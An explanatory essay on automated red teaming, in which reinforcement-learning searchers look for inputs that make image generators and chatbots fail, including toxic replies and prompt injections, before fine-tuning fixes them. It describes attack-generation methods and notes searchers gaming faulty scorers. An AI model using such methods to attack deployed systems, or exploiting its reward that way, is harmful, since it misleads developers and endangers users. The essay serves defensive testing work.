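# Using failures found by reinforcement learning to make generative models fail less often

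## Finding failures by search and then fixing them

A generative model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of examples, that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots run on generative models, as do image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines how the model responds by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many small computing units during training, and engineers can tell little from the finished model about where it will fail. Developers find failures by testing the model, but they can try only a tiny part of what users will one day type. Some researchers therefore train a second program to search for inputs on which the first one fails, and then use those failures to correct the first.

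Developers usually correct these failures by fine-tuning the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes fine-tuning as a stage that follows pre-training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It is the natural way to fix failures because it needs much less computing than pre-training.

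The search uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A program called the agent takes an action in a given situation and receives a number as a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Here the agent changes the input of another model, the target model, and earns a high reward when the target model's output is bad. Reinforcement learning is known for exploiting loopholes in a reward. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a post about robotics, proposes using that tendency to find failures by training an agent to arrange a robot's surroundings, with the negative of the robot's own reward for doing its job as the agent's reward.

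### What counts as a failure

A searcher needs a line between a bad output and a tolerable one. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, draw it with a score. Let m be a function that scores outputs, y the output of the target model, y_human the output a person would want, and C the conditions under which the model is working. The model fails under C if

Δ(m(y_human), m(y) | C) > ε

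where Δ is the discrepancy between the two scores and ε is a threshold of zero or more. In the simplest case Δ is a subtraction, the score of the wanted output minus the score of the actual one.

One prompt for Stable Diffusion was "Create an image of a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office". Its conditions are "unique", "scientist" and "corporate office", the words that fill the gaps in a template. Suppose raters would give a clear, natural picture of this scene 9 out of 10, but they give the model's picture, which has a smeared face, a 4. The discrepancy is 5, so the picture counts as a failure if the threshold is 3 but not if it is 6.

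An example for text is a question that asks a chatbot for its phone number. A chatbot has none, so a good reply contains no number. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that a chatbot built by DeepMind sometimes replied with a real phone number, in one case a hospital's. A pattern-matching rule can score replies, giving 1 to a reply that contains no phone number and 0 to a reply that does. The wanted reply scores 1 and the actual reply scores 0, so the discrepancy is 1, which exceeds any threshold below 1.

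Whoever runs the test chooses m and ε, so a count of failures means little without them. The definition also fits some faults better than others. A model that draws scientists as men nearly every time may well be failing, even though no single picture of a male scientist is a failure. Detecting this fault requires a score computed over many pictures. Perez and colleagues therefore treat such skews separately, as harmful distributions of text.

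### Discover, summarise, restructure

Sagar and colleagues build a three-step loop on their definition. In the discovery step, the searcher looks for failures. For Stable Diffusion, it could combine three attributes, three professions and three places in 21 sentence templates, which makes 567 possible prompts, few enough for a patient person to try them all. The case for a search depends on larger spaces, and they ran theirs with up to 15,625 different actions.

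The summary shows a person the regions where the target model fails, the regions where it works, and the regions the searcher never visited. The person then uses knowledge of the real world to pick the failures worth fixing, in practice with one to four pieces of feedback. For example, suppose an autonomous car's object detector fails equally often in rain and in snow. If the car will drive in a tropical city, its engineers can ignore failures in snow and work on those in rain.

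Restructuring means fine-tuning the target model away from the chosen failures. A failure mode is a group of inputs with a shared feature on which the model tends to fail. Sagar and colleagues warn that trying to fix one failure mode may make another worse, and they address this by running the loop again.

They conclude that the discoveries "can be used to reduce common failures". They count failures as reduced if the average discrepancy under the conditions the user selected is smaller after fine-tuning than before. A model could meet that standard and still fail on every one of those inputs, only by a smaller margin, and the standard does not cover any other conditions. Their use of "common" is even looser. The frequencies they plot come from the search, which deliberately steers towards failures, whereas users care about failures that make up a large share of all failures in ordinary use.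 The rain and snow example suggests that they were aware of this difference, but they leave it to the person in the middle of the loop to account for it.

### From aircraft to chatbots

The search half of the method is older than the generative models researchers now use it on. Ritchie Lee and others introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. An agent controlled the chance elements of simulated flights and searched for the most likely sequences of events that led to a near-collision in the air. Likelihood matters because a tester who controls a simulated world can almost always produce a failure, for example by making another car swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to prevent a crash. A model of how probable each disturbance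 is keeps the search on failures that might actually happen.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their agent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It found collisions because the driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. They chose this software knowing it was unsafe, so the exercise tested the search rather than the car. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, stated that the purpose was to find likely failures and report them to the developers, so that human engineers could fix them before deployment.

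Perez and colleagues applied this search to language models. They call it red teaming, which the later paper *STAR* (2024) describes as an umbrella term for adversarial probing of a system. One language model writes questions, the target model replies, and a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) judges whether each reply is harmful. They generated the questions in four ways, one of which was reinforcement learning. A simpler method, just prompting the questioning model to ask about phone numbers, led the target chatbot to give a phone number in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

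They mostly offered suggestions for fixing the failures. They traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which developers could delete before training the next version. They left training the target model on its own failures, or training both models jointly, to future work. The AI company Anthropic also aimed to reduce harmful outputs as well as find them, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

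Sagar and colleagues then combined the search with fine-tuning the target model. They named only one other work that treats finding failures in such models as a reinforcement learning problem, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), and left out Perez and colleagues' work from 2022. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* continued this line of research at the end of 2024.

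### How it differs from related methods

Developers also train chatbots directly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the target model is the agent and earns reward for outputs that people prefer. In failure search, the agent is a separate program that earns reward when the target model produces bad outputs, and the target model changes only afterwards. Sagar and colleagues add that their method requires less work from people, who give a few answers after the search instead of comparing many outputs. This is true of the summary step, but one version of their image experiment also used 1,000 pieces of human feedback to supply the reward during the search.

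Adversarial examples are also related to this work. They typically change a few pixels or a single character to make a model err. Perez and colleagues observe that the examples in earlier work tend to look arbitrary or unintelligible, which makes them a poor guide to where and why a model behaves badly. The failure searches described here use changes that a person can name and a user might make, such as another profession in the prompt, a darker photograph, or a different but well-formed question. Protecting a model against tiny changes does not reliably protect it against these larger ones. Sagar and colleagues found that an image classifier trained to withstand small perturbations still failed on images further from the originals.

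A benchmark is a fixed list of test inputs. It gives a failure rate for comparing models, but it can't reveal failures on inputs outside the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": pre-deployment test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. A search can adapt to the model under test, but the share of failures among its trials doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a failure. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that there are no failures to find. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this about search-based testing in general, and contrast it with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model has no violations but works poorly on large systems.

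### The argument in five premises

The case for search and repair as a way to make models fail less often rests on five premises:

1. The failures the search finds are real and common.
2. A fix removes them.
3. The fix does not move them elsewhere.
4. The fix also covers failures the search did not find.
5. The gain holds in ordinary use.

Some bookkeeping shows how they hang together. Let s be the share of all failures that belong to the failure modes found, f the fraction of those that the fix removes, g the fraction of the remaining failures that it removes as well, and d the number of new failures it causes, as a share of the old total. Then

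failure rate after ÷ failure rate before = 1 − s·f − (1 − s)·g + d

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 requests, the search finds failure modes that account for 30 of those failures, and the fix removes 24 of the 30. If nothing else changes, 76 failures remain. If the fix also causes 24 new failures elsewhere, the total is back to 100. A fall in one failure mode accompanied by a rise in another is called displacement. If the modes found account for only 3 of the 100 failures, fixing them completely still leaves 97, so the number of failures remaining depends almost entirely on g.

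False alarms lower s too. A table in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* lists a polite reply about whether a cat can be a friend that the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic. Fixing that "failure" would remove nothing that users mind. A commenter on the Interconnects post worried instead that a robot may learn more from broad coverage of the possible cases, including rare ones, than from the hardest cases an adversary can find.

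The fifth premise concerns where these four quantities come from. A laboratory estimates them on inputs it chooses, but users send other inputs, and some users are attackers who change their approach once the old one stops working.

### Four measures of success

Researchers can check a fix in four ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | Procedure | What a good result leaves open |
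|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Run the fixed model on the same failing inputs that went into the fix | The model may have memorised them |
| Held-out test | Run it on failing inputs kept out of the fix | These inputs may share the blind spots of the search that produced them |
| Renewed search | Let a searcher look for failures again, this time in the fixed model | The searcher may be weak, or its range of actions too narrow |
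| Failure rate in ordinary use | Count failures among real users' requests before and after the fix | Requests change over time, and some failures escape notice |

Sagar and colleagues' definition of reduced failures requires only a replay test or a held-out test, depending on which inputs were used in the fix. Neither is likely to catch displacement, because both check where the model used to fail. A new search can catch it if the searcher is trained from scratch on the fixed model. An old policy targets the old failures, so it may find few even if the model now fails just as often elsewhere.

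Lee and colleagues developed a variant that would suit this purpose well. Their differential stress testing runs two systems in parallel and rewards the agent for finding situations in which the system under test fails and the baseline does not. With the fixed model as the system under test and the original as the baseline, the search would target failures that the fix introduced. It would still not give the ratio in the equation above, which requires counting failures among real requests. The developers who run the product are best placed to count them.

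## How reinforcement learning finds failures

The Stable Diffusion search by Sagar and colleagues uses 21 templates, each describing a person doing something, such as giving a speech, gardening or building a robot. The searcher fills the gaps in a template with one of 27 combinations of an attribute (unique, distinctive or cool), a profession (scientist, artist or professor) and a place (corporate office, research center or classroom).

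The template is the situation, or state, and the combination is the action. In each round, the searcher gets a random template, picks a combination and earns a reward that depends on the picture Stable Diffusion generates. The searcher needs access only to these pictures, not to Stable Diffusion's inner workings.

### Scoring the pictures

In one version of the experiment, people scored each picture for bias and for quality, typically from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of bias × quality. The stated aim was to find the combinations with the worst quality and the most bias. Multiplying the scores serves that aim only if a high quality score means a bad picture. If 10 means excellent, a well-drawn picture with scores of 8 for bias and 9 for quality has a product of 72, while an equally biased but smeared picture with a quality score of 2 has a product of 16. Sagar and colleagues write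 only that 10 is the highest score, so it is unclear whether the reward was higher for good pictures or bad ones.

The other version used CLIP, a model that converts texts and pictures into vectors (lists of numbers) in such a way that a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. The reward was

r = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity of prompt and picture)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture with a similarity of 0.30 to its prompt gives a reward of 70, and a worse match with a similarity of 0.20 gives a reward of 80.

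The searcher learned similar policies from both rewards, and the team concluded that CLIP can stand in for human raters. Using CLIP would save a lot of work, but it scores one picture at a time, so it gives the searcher little reward for finding a skew towards men.

### Learning which combinations fail

The searcher keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward it can expect from each action in each state. After every round it corrects the estimate:

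new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the template, a the chosen combination, r the reward, and s′ the next template. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how much each result changes the estimate.

Suppose the searcher's estimate for "cool artist in a classroom" in the gardening template is 40, the picture earns a reward of 70, and the best estimate for the next template is 50. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 40 + 0.1 × (70 + 0.9 × 50 − 40) = 47.5. The estimate rises because the picture was worse than predicted, which makes this combination more promising for finding failures.

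The future term matters little in this experiment because the words chosen for one template don't affect which template comes next. So the rule mostly keeps a running average of how badly each combination does. Sagar and colleagues leave the future term out of their own rule for broad exploration. The printed formula for that rule subtracts Q(s′, a′), where the standard one would subtract Q(s, a).

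A table could hold the estimates for all 567 pairs of template and combination, but it would become unmanageable for larger spaces. The team therefore used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and estimates the Q-value of every action. It can produce reasonable estimates even for states that did not appear in training. The DQN also stores past rounds and trains on random samples of them, which keeps a run of similar rounds from dominating the training.

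The searcher picks an action at random with probability ε, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never learn about the others. The team lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.6 during training, so even at the end the searcher chose at random in 60% of rounds.

The search has two modes. In broad exploration, the searcher can jump to any combination, which shows roughly where failures lie. In fine exploration, it starts from a known point and makes small changes until the target model fails. For ResNet50, an image classifier, the changes were to rotation, darkness and saturation. Each step lowered the searcher's score by 5 points, so shorter routes to a failure scored higher. The searcher mostly increased the darkness and changed the other two less, which suggests that poor light is the quickest way to make this classifier fail. Fine exploration suits quantities like these,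 which vary on a scale, but words have no such scale, since "professor" is no further from "artist" than "scientist" is.

### What the failure count measures

Sagar and colleagues compared the DQN with simpler strategies. Random search picks prompts at random. Greedy search raises the chance of picking a prompt again after it has led to a failure, by a weight that the team varied. Threshold search stays with one prompt until it sees five successes in a row. For Stable Diffusion the results were:

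| Search | Count | Entropy | Equally used combinations with that entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31 | 4.32 | 20 |
| Greedy, weight 0.01 | 19 | 4.25 | 19 |
| Greedy, weight 0.1 | 18 | 4.28 | 19 |
| Greedy, weight 0.5 | 28 | 4.29 | 20 |
| Threshold | 20 | 4.26 | 19 |
| DQN | 85 | 3.65 | 13 |

Entropy measures how evenly a searcher spreads its choices. If the searcher uses combination i in a share pᵢ of its rounds, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The values in the table must be in bits (base-2 logarithms), because natural logarithms would give at most 3.30 for 27 combinations. Using n combinations equally often gives log₂ n bits, and the last column converts each entropy back to n.

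The DQN may still have strongly favoured one combination, even though its entropy is about the same as if it had chosen evenly among 13. A searcher that picked one combination in 40% of rounds and chose at random in the other 60%, as ε = 0.6 would allow, would have an entropy of 3.70, almost exactly the DQN's.

The team interpreted the higher count as more failures discovered, but it can't be a count of distinct combinations, because there are only 27. If the DQN produced 85 failures, at least 58 repeated a combination that had already failed, though perhaps in another template.

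It is doubtful that the count is even a total. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the table gives 33 for random search and 499 for the DQN. AlexNet gets about 43% of ordinary test photographs wrong, so random search should have found hundreds of failures if the counts come from the 1,000-step runs that the team timed. The same team labels the corresponding row "max count" in a later paper, which suggests that the number may cover only the most frequent combination. If so, the DQN's 85 against random search's 31 would mainly show that the DQN repeated itself more.

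Another weakness of the comparison is that the simpler strategies chose which template to test, whereas the DQN chose which combination to put into a random template. A fairer baseline would have kept a running average of the reward for each of the 27 combinations and favoured those with the highest averages. The results show that the DQN concentrated on inputs with high rewards, but not that it needed a neural network to do so.

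### Three learning algorithms

The later paper, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, October 2024), used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to automate much of the manual work. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which raised the number of different words in them from 61 to 1,310. It also scored each picture by how far it strayed from the prompt.

A screening step dropped words that contributed less than average to the reward. This shrinks the search, but it can remove a word that causes failures only next to one particular other word. Yet the team chose to search combinations because several factors together often cause models to fail.

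They also tried two other learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). Except in its random rounds, a DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it can keep choosing an action that had only a small early lead. PPO and A2C learn a probability for each action and choose at random according to those probabilities, so less likely actions still have some chance of being chosen. Both adjust the probabilities according to how much better an action did than expected, and PPO also limits how much each update can change them.

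| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max count | 812 | 26 | 47 |
| Total reward | 362,130 | 444,624 | 437,238 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 5.95 | 5.60 |
| Equally used combinations with that entropy | 3 | 62 | 49 |

Sagar and colleagues conclude that a DQN is good at finding one failure quickly, while PPO and A2C are better at finding many kinds. The entropies are consistent with this, but the rewards complicate it. An appendix lists a grid of 64 combinations, made from four attributes, four professions and four places, and a larger set of 900. The worst failures they report all fall within the smaller grid. If the algorithms searched that grid, the highest possible entropy was 6 bits, so PPO, at 5.95, was choosing combinations almost at random.

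Yet PPO collected 23% more reward than the DQN. If the runs were equally long, the DQN had settled on a combination that was worse than average at causing failures. A searcher can therefore strongly favor one combination without having found the target model's worst fault. The comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much PPO and A2C had learned.

### Searchers that write free text

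No set of templates covers everything that chatbot users can type, so researchers such as Perez and colleagues use a language model as the searcher. The searcher writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and each token is an action. The reward comes after the target model answers the finished question. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense, so researchers start with a model that can already write English.

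*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the expected value of

R(y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

R(y) scores how bad the target model's reply y is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the searcher's probabilities π have moved from those of the original language model, π_ref. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without this penalty, the searcher could drift into gibberish that happens to trigger bad replies from the target model, and those failures would be weak evidence of what real users will encounter.

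This objective does not reward the searcher for finding more than one failure. Suppose three questions make the target model give a toxic reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Asking each a third of the time earns an average reward of 0.8, while asking only the first earns 0.9. Training therefore pushes the searcher towards a single question, although a developer would want to know about all three. Raising β restores some variety, but the MIT-led team found that it also makes the searcher much less successful, because it keeps the searcher close to the original language model, which was never good at finding failures.

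### Remedies for repetition

To remedy this, the MIT-led team gives its searcher one bonus for randomness and another for writing questions unlike its earlier ones, both in wording (how many short word sequences they share) and in meaning (how close their vectors are). Each time the searcher repeats a question, the question becomes less novel and its total reward falls, until a new question earns a higher one.

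They tested this on two kinds of task. When the target model had to continue a piece of text, the searcher caused about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied questions. When the target model had to follow instructions, the searcher caused more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning and asked more varied questions. Another group's method, which rewards varied replies from the target model, did not have the same effect, because questions the searcher has already asked can also produce varied replies.

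*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, from OpenAI, gets variety by giving the searcher goals written by a separate language model. That model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no test of success. One harmless goal is to make the target model urge the user to exercise every day. A judge model then reads the target's reply, and the reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is "yes". Because the goal keeps changing, the searcher can't rely on one successful input.

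This also makes it possible to search for prompt injections, which are unauthorised instructions, often hidden in an email or web page, that the model wrongly follows. A toxicity classifier doesn't help here, because the unwanted behaviour may be as harmless as replying in the wrong language.

The OpenAI researchers found that the searcher still relied on a small set of tactics, whatever the goal. They then let it make several attempts in a row, with its earlier attempts visible, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing in style from those before it.

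Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed the objective itself. (This is Seanie Lee, not the Ritchie Lee of adaptive stress testing.) Their searcher does not try to maximise the reward. It tries to produce each question x with a probability proportional to its reward:

R(x) = exp((1/β) · E[log p(toxic | x, y)]) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

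The left factor grows with a classifier's confidence that the target model's replies y are toxic, averaged over several replies. The right factor grows with how natural the question is, as measured by the original language model. The constants β and γ, which differ from those in the earlier formulas, set how sharply the two factors separate good questions from bad ones.

Suppose there are only three questions, with rewards of 10, 9 and 1. A searcher that maximises reward ends up generating only the first, while one that samples in proportion to reward generates them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the questions are equally natural, halving β squares the rewards to 100, 81 and 1, and the shares become about 55%, 45% and 0.5%.

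The searcher can't add up the rewards of all possible questions, so it learns an estimate Z of the sum. For each question it minimises

(log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])²

where p(x) is the probability that it writes x. The expression is zero exactly when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

Balancing β and γ was hard, especially against chatbots that refuse most hostile questions, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every first-stage question that scored above set thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then went back to the original language model and trained it to imitate these questions, weighting each equally. With Meta's Llama 2 as the target model, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

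They then trained searchers against Gemma-2b-it, a small chatbot from Google, and tried 1,024 questions from each searcher on other chatbots. The success rate is the share of questions that led to a reply the classifier judged toxic.

| Searcher | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| With novelty reward | 0% | 0% on all |
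| Proportional sampling, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| Proportional sampling, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

Plain reinforcement learning scores best in the first column, at 98%, but it produced almost the same question every time, so it found little more than one distinct failure.

The zeros for the novelty reward are harder to interpret. The MIT-led team reported that their method provoked toxic replies from a Llama 2 model with heavy safety training, while Lee and colleagues got none with a novelty reward from Llama 2 or Gemma. One likely reason for the zeros is that when the target model refuses nearly everything, novelty is the only part of the reward the searcher can still increase, so it writes ever stranger questions that don't work. The setups also differed, and each team had more reason to tune its own method than its rival's. The result shows that a novelty reward can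 fail badly, but not that it usually will.

### A searcher for many goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train a searcher that accepts any goal in plain language. They started from Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. For every goal, a larger model wrote examples, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for a judge. The searcher received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

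Training raised the average attack success rate, here the share of generated attacks that worked, from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on goals held back from training. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged success on the first group of goals and fixed detection programs judged it on the second. On some of the held-back goals, performance peaked early in training and then fell, a sign that the searcher was overfitting to the goals used in training.

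Reinforcement learning did not increase variety by itself. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained searchers. Lee and colleagues saw a greater loss of variety, with near-total repetition. The loss was probably smaller here because each input to the searcher already specified a goal, an example and a disguise.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried giving the searcher an extra reward for attacks unlike the untrained model's. In one setup, this increased variety and success on new goals but slightly reduced success on familiar ones. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the searcher became nearly useless. They suspect that better tuning would help but lacked the computing power to check. So far, building variety into the searcher's inputs looks more dependable than rewarding it.

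### Search without reinforcement learning

In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped image generators' failures without using reinforcement learning. They listed 758 things, such as "dog" or "table", and 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping", and arranged the combinations as a tree. The top layer holds each thing alone, the next adds one attribute and the third adds another. A language model marked which pairings make sense.

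They generated 25 pictures for each combination. A model that can read images then answered multiple-choice questions about what each picture showed. A combination counted as failing if fewer than 80% of the answers matched the prompt.

The full tree has about 7.36 million combinations, too many to test at 25 pictures each, so the search used two shortcuts. If the image generator couldn't draw a dog, the search skipped all combinations that added attributes to "dog", on the assumption that extra attributes make a picture harder to draw. The team admits there are exceptions, since "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry". The search also trained a small neural network on the results so far to predict which untested combinations would fail, and tested those first. This roughly doubled the rate at which it found failures.

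In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search tested 439,467 combinations and found 247,430 that failed. These were 162 things on their own, 113,418 with one attribute and 133,850 with two. In the newer SDXL Turbo, it found 439,942 failures. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. SDXL Turbo, the stronger model, passed more tests in the upper layers, so the search skipped less and tested over a million combinations. The failure rates among tested combinations, 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42% for SDXL Turbo, compare the models better, although they too depend on what the search skipped.

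Unlike the DQN's count, these totals include only distinct combinations. They still depend on the judge, which agreed with people on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes. If the judge is wrong equally often about correct and incorrect attributes, a generator that gets an attribute right in 91% of pictures will score below 80% and count as failing. Many of the quarter of a million failures may therefore be borderline.

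### Choosing a search method

The choice of method should depend largely on the size and shape of the input space. For the 567 prompts of the original Stable Diffusion experiment, few methods are likely to do better than testing every prompt. At 25 pictures per prompt, this would take 14,175 pictures, or just under six hours at the speed Sagar and colleagues report, and would give a failure rate for every prompt.

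A tree search is preferable when the space is too large to test in full but consists of parts that people can list. It finds the smallest combination that causes a failure, so an engineer learns whether the model fails on "table" or only on "wooden table". The search can require many pictures, and the one on Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed about 11 million. A more modest target requires far less testing. In the third layer, finding 10,000 failing combinations took only about 12,500 tests. The main limitation is the vocabulary, which in *Failure Atlas* covers one kind of thing at a time with at most two attributes, so the search could not detect that a model confuses two people in the same picture.

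Reinforcement learning makes the most sense when nobody can list all the possible inputs, as with free text, or when a failure takes a sequence of steps, as in the aircraft simulations. Training takes a lot of computation, but a trained searcher can generate new test questions quickly, and some of the work can be reused for other target models. Lee and colleagues adapted a searcher to a new chatbot by scoring the searcher's stored questions against that chatbot and repeating only the short second stage of training.

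## Whether the failures found are real and common

A searcher counts a failure whenever the scorer gives the target model's output a bad enough score. The score may be wrong, in which case there is nothing to fix. Or the output may really be bad, but hardly anyone makes the request that produced it.

### How a searcher exploits a faulty scorer

A searcher earns the same reward whether an output is bad or is wrongly scored as bad. Suppose a classifier flags every harmful reply, but also 1% of harmless ones. If the target model gives harmful replies to 20% of randomly chosen questions, about 4% of the flagged replies are false alarms. If a better target model gives harmful replies to only 0.1% of questions, about 91% of the flagged replies are false alarms. A searcher can produce an even larger share of false alarms than random questions do. If harmless replies about some topic always set off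 the classifier, the searcher can earn full reward by asking only about that topic.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran into this problem with a rule-based grader in *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red is a searcher that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. In one example, the target model was told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies for them. The searcher asked for a reply in Chinese. Answering in Chinese is reasonable, but the program counted the characters as a violation. The OpenAI team calls such ambiguous cases a common trick of its searchers. Training the target model on this "failure" could teach it to avoid Chinese.

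Image judges have a similar weakness. In *Failure Atlas*, the judge chose between the right answer, up to five similar alternatives, "Others" and "Can not answer". Its errors may not be spread evenly. If it always misreads one attribute, every pairing with that attribute has a success rate of at most 50% and counts as a failure, which could add hundreds of false failures to the map. Chen and colleagues found that generating more than 25 pictures per prompt changed the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points on average. So 25 pictures are enough to average out chance, but generating more would not correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

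Sometimes the formula for the reward is itself at fault. Sagar and colleagues also searched for failures in models that summarise text, with the reward

r = (1 − BLEU) × length of the summary

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. A 60-word summary with a BLEU score of 0.4 gets a reward of 36, while a 20-word summary with a score of 0.1 gets only 18. The reward therefore favors the first summary, although it is closer to what a person wrote. BLEU also gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

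The human-feedback reward for images, bias × quality, is higher for good pictures than for equally biased poor ones if a quality score of 10 means excellent. Using bias × (10 − quality) would fix this. A picture with a bias score of 8 would then get a reward of 8 if its quality were 9, and 64 if its quality were 2.

The searcher learned similar policies from this reward and from CLIP's, which is higher for poor matches, so the raters may have used 10 for the worst quality. But the policies could also be similar because differences in bias outweighed differences in quality, or because the searcher learned little from either reward.

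The scoring of invalid pictures, such as completely black ones, is also unclear. In the main text they get −1 for bias or quality, but in the appendix only bias can be −1. If a rater gave −1 for both, the product would be +1, more than a valid picture with a bias score of 0 would get.

### Checking the finds

One remedy is to check each failure before rewarding the searcher for it. Wallace and colleagues use programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, which earn a reward of 0. An attack is invalid if it changes something that a real attacker could not reach. For example, the searcher is allowed to change one web page that the target model reads, but not the search tool. In tests of whether the target model gives harmful help, other filters reject conversations that no plausible user would have and requests that already contain the harmful information.

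These checks mostly concern the input, so they can miss mistakes in grading the output, as with the reply in Chinese. People can catch some of these mistakes. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 on a collection of attacks written by people, the automatic grader recorded one successful attack, but human inspection showed the grader was wrong. Inspection is most useful for models that rarely fail, because there are fewer reported failures to read and a larger share of them are false alarms.

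*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, a search method that repeatedly rephrases a starting question and keeps the versions that lead to more toxic replies. This is an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. Human raters found the resulting questions natural and similar to human interactions, and domain experts judged the replies significantly more toxic than the replies to the original questions. This is good evidence that the failures are real, but a question can sound natural even if few users ask it.

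A failure can also be real but give engineers nothing to fix. In the pedestrian-crossing simulations by Koren and colleagues, the searcher caused collisions in all three scenarios, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. Only one collision suggested a way to change the car, by having it look for people beyond the kerb. The team had counted every collision as a failure, and proposed instead counting only those for which the car was responsible.

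*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) added information from a formal set of rules about responsible driving to the searcher's reward. The searcher then found many cases in which the car responded improperly. A separate reward for paths unlike earlier ones made the failures more varied, but the paper left combining the two rewards for future work.

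### How much a failure mode contributes

How much a failure mode matters to users depends on how often they make the requests that trigger it. Divide all requests into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of requests that are of kind k, and pₖ the probability that the target model fails on such a request. The overall failure rate is

F = Σ wₖ · pₖ

Suppose the model fails on only two kinds of request:

| Kind | Share of requests | Probability of failure | Contribution to the overall rate |
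|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| B | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| All others | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.09% |

A searcher rewarded only for finding failures will settle on B, where nine out of ten attempts produce one. But even a perfect fix for B lowers the overall failure rate only from 2.09% to 2.00%, while halving the failures in A lowers it to 1.09%. In the earlier equation for the effect of a fix, s is about 0.04 for a search that finds only B, because B accounts for about 4% of all failures.

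The failure count from a search is therefore a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. If the searcher tries A and B 500 times each, it will find about 100 failures in A and 450 in B. The overall failure rate in the search is 55%, and B looks like by far the bigger problem.

### Rewarding likely inputs

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by adding the likelihood of the input to the reward. In the aircraft simulations by Lee and colleagues, the searcher chooses a disturbance x, such as a change in the other aircraft's movement, in each state s. Its reward is

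- log p(x | s) for each step before the end;
- a constant of zero or more if the simulation ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the simulation was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in a failure, the most probable one gets the highest reward. Suppose one sequence needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another needs three with probabilities of 0.3 each. The products are 0.010 and 0.027, so the second sequence gets the higher reward.

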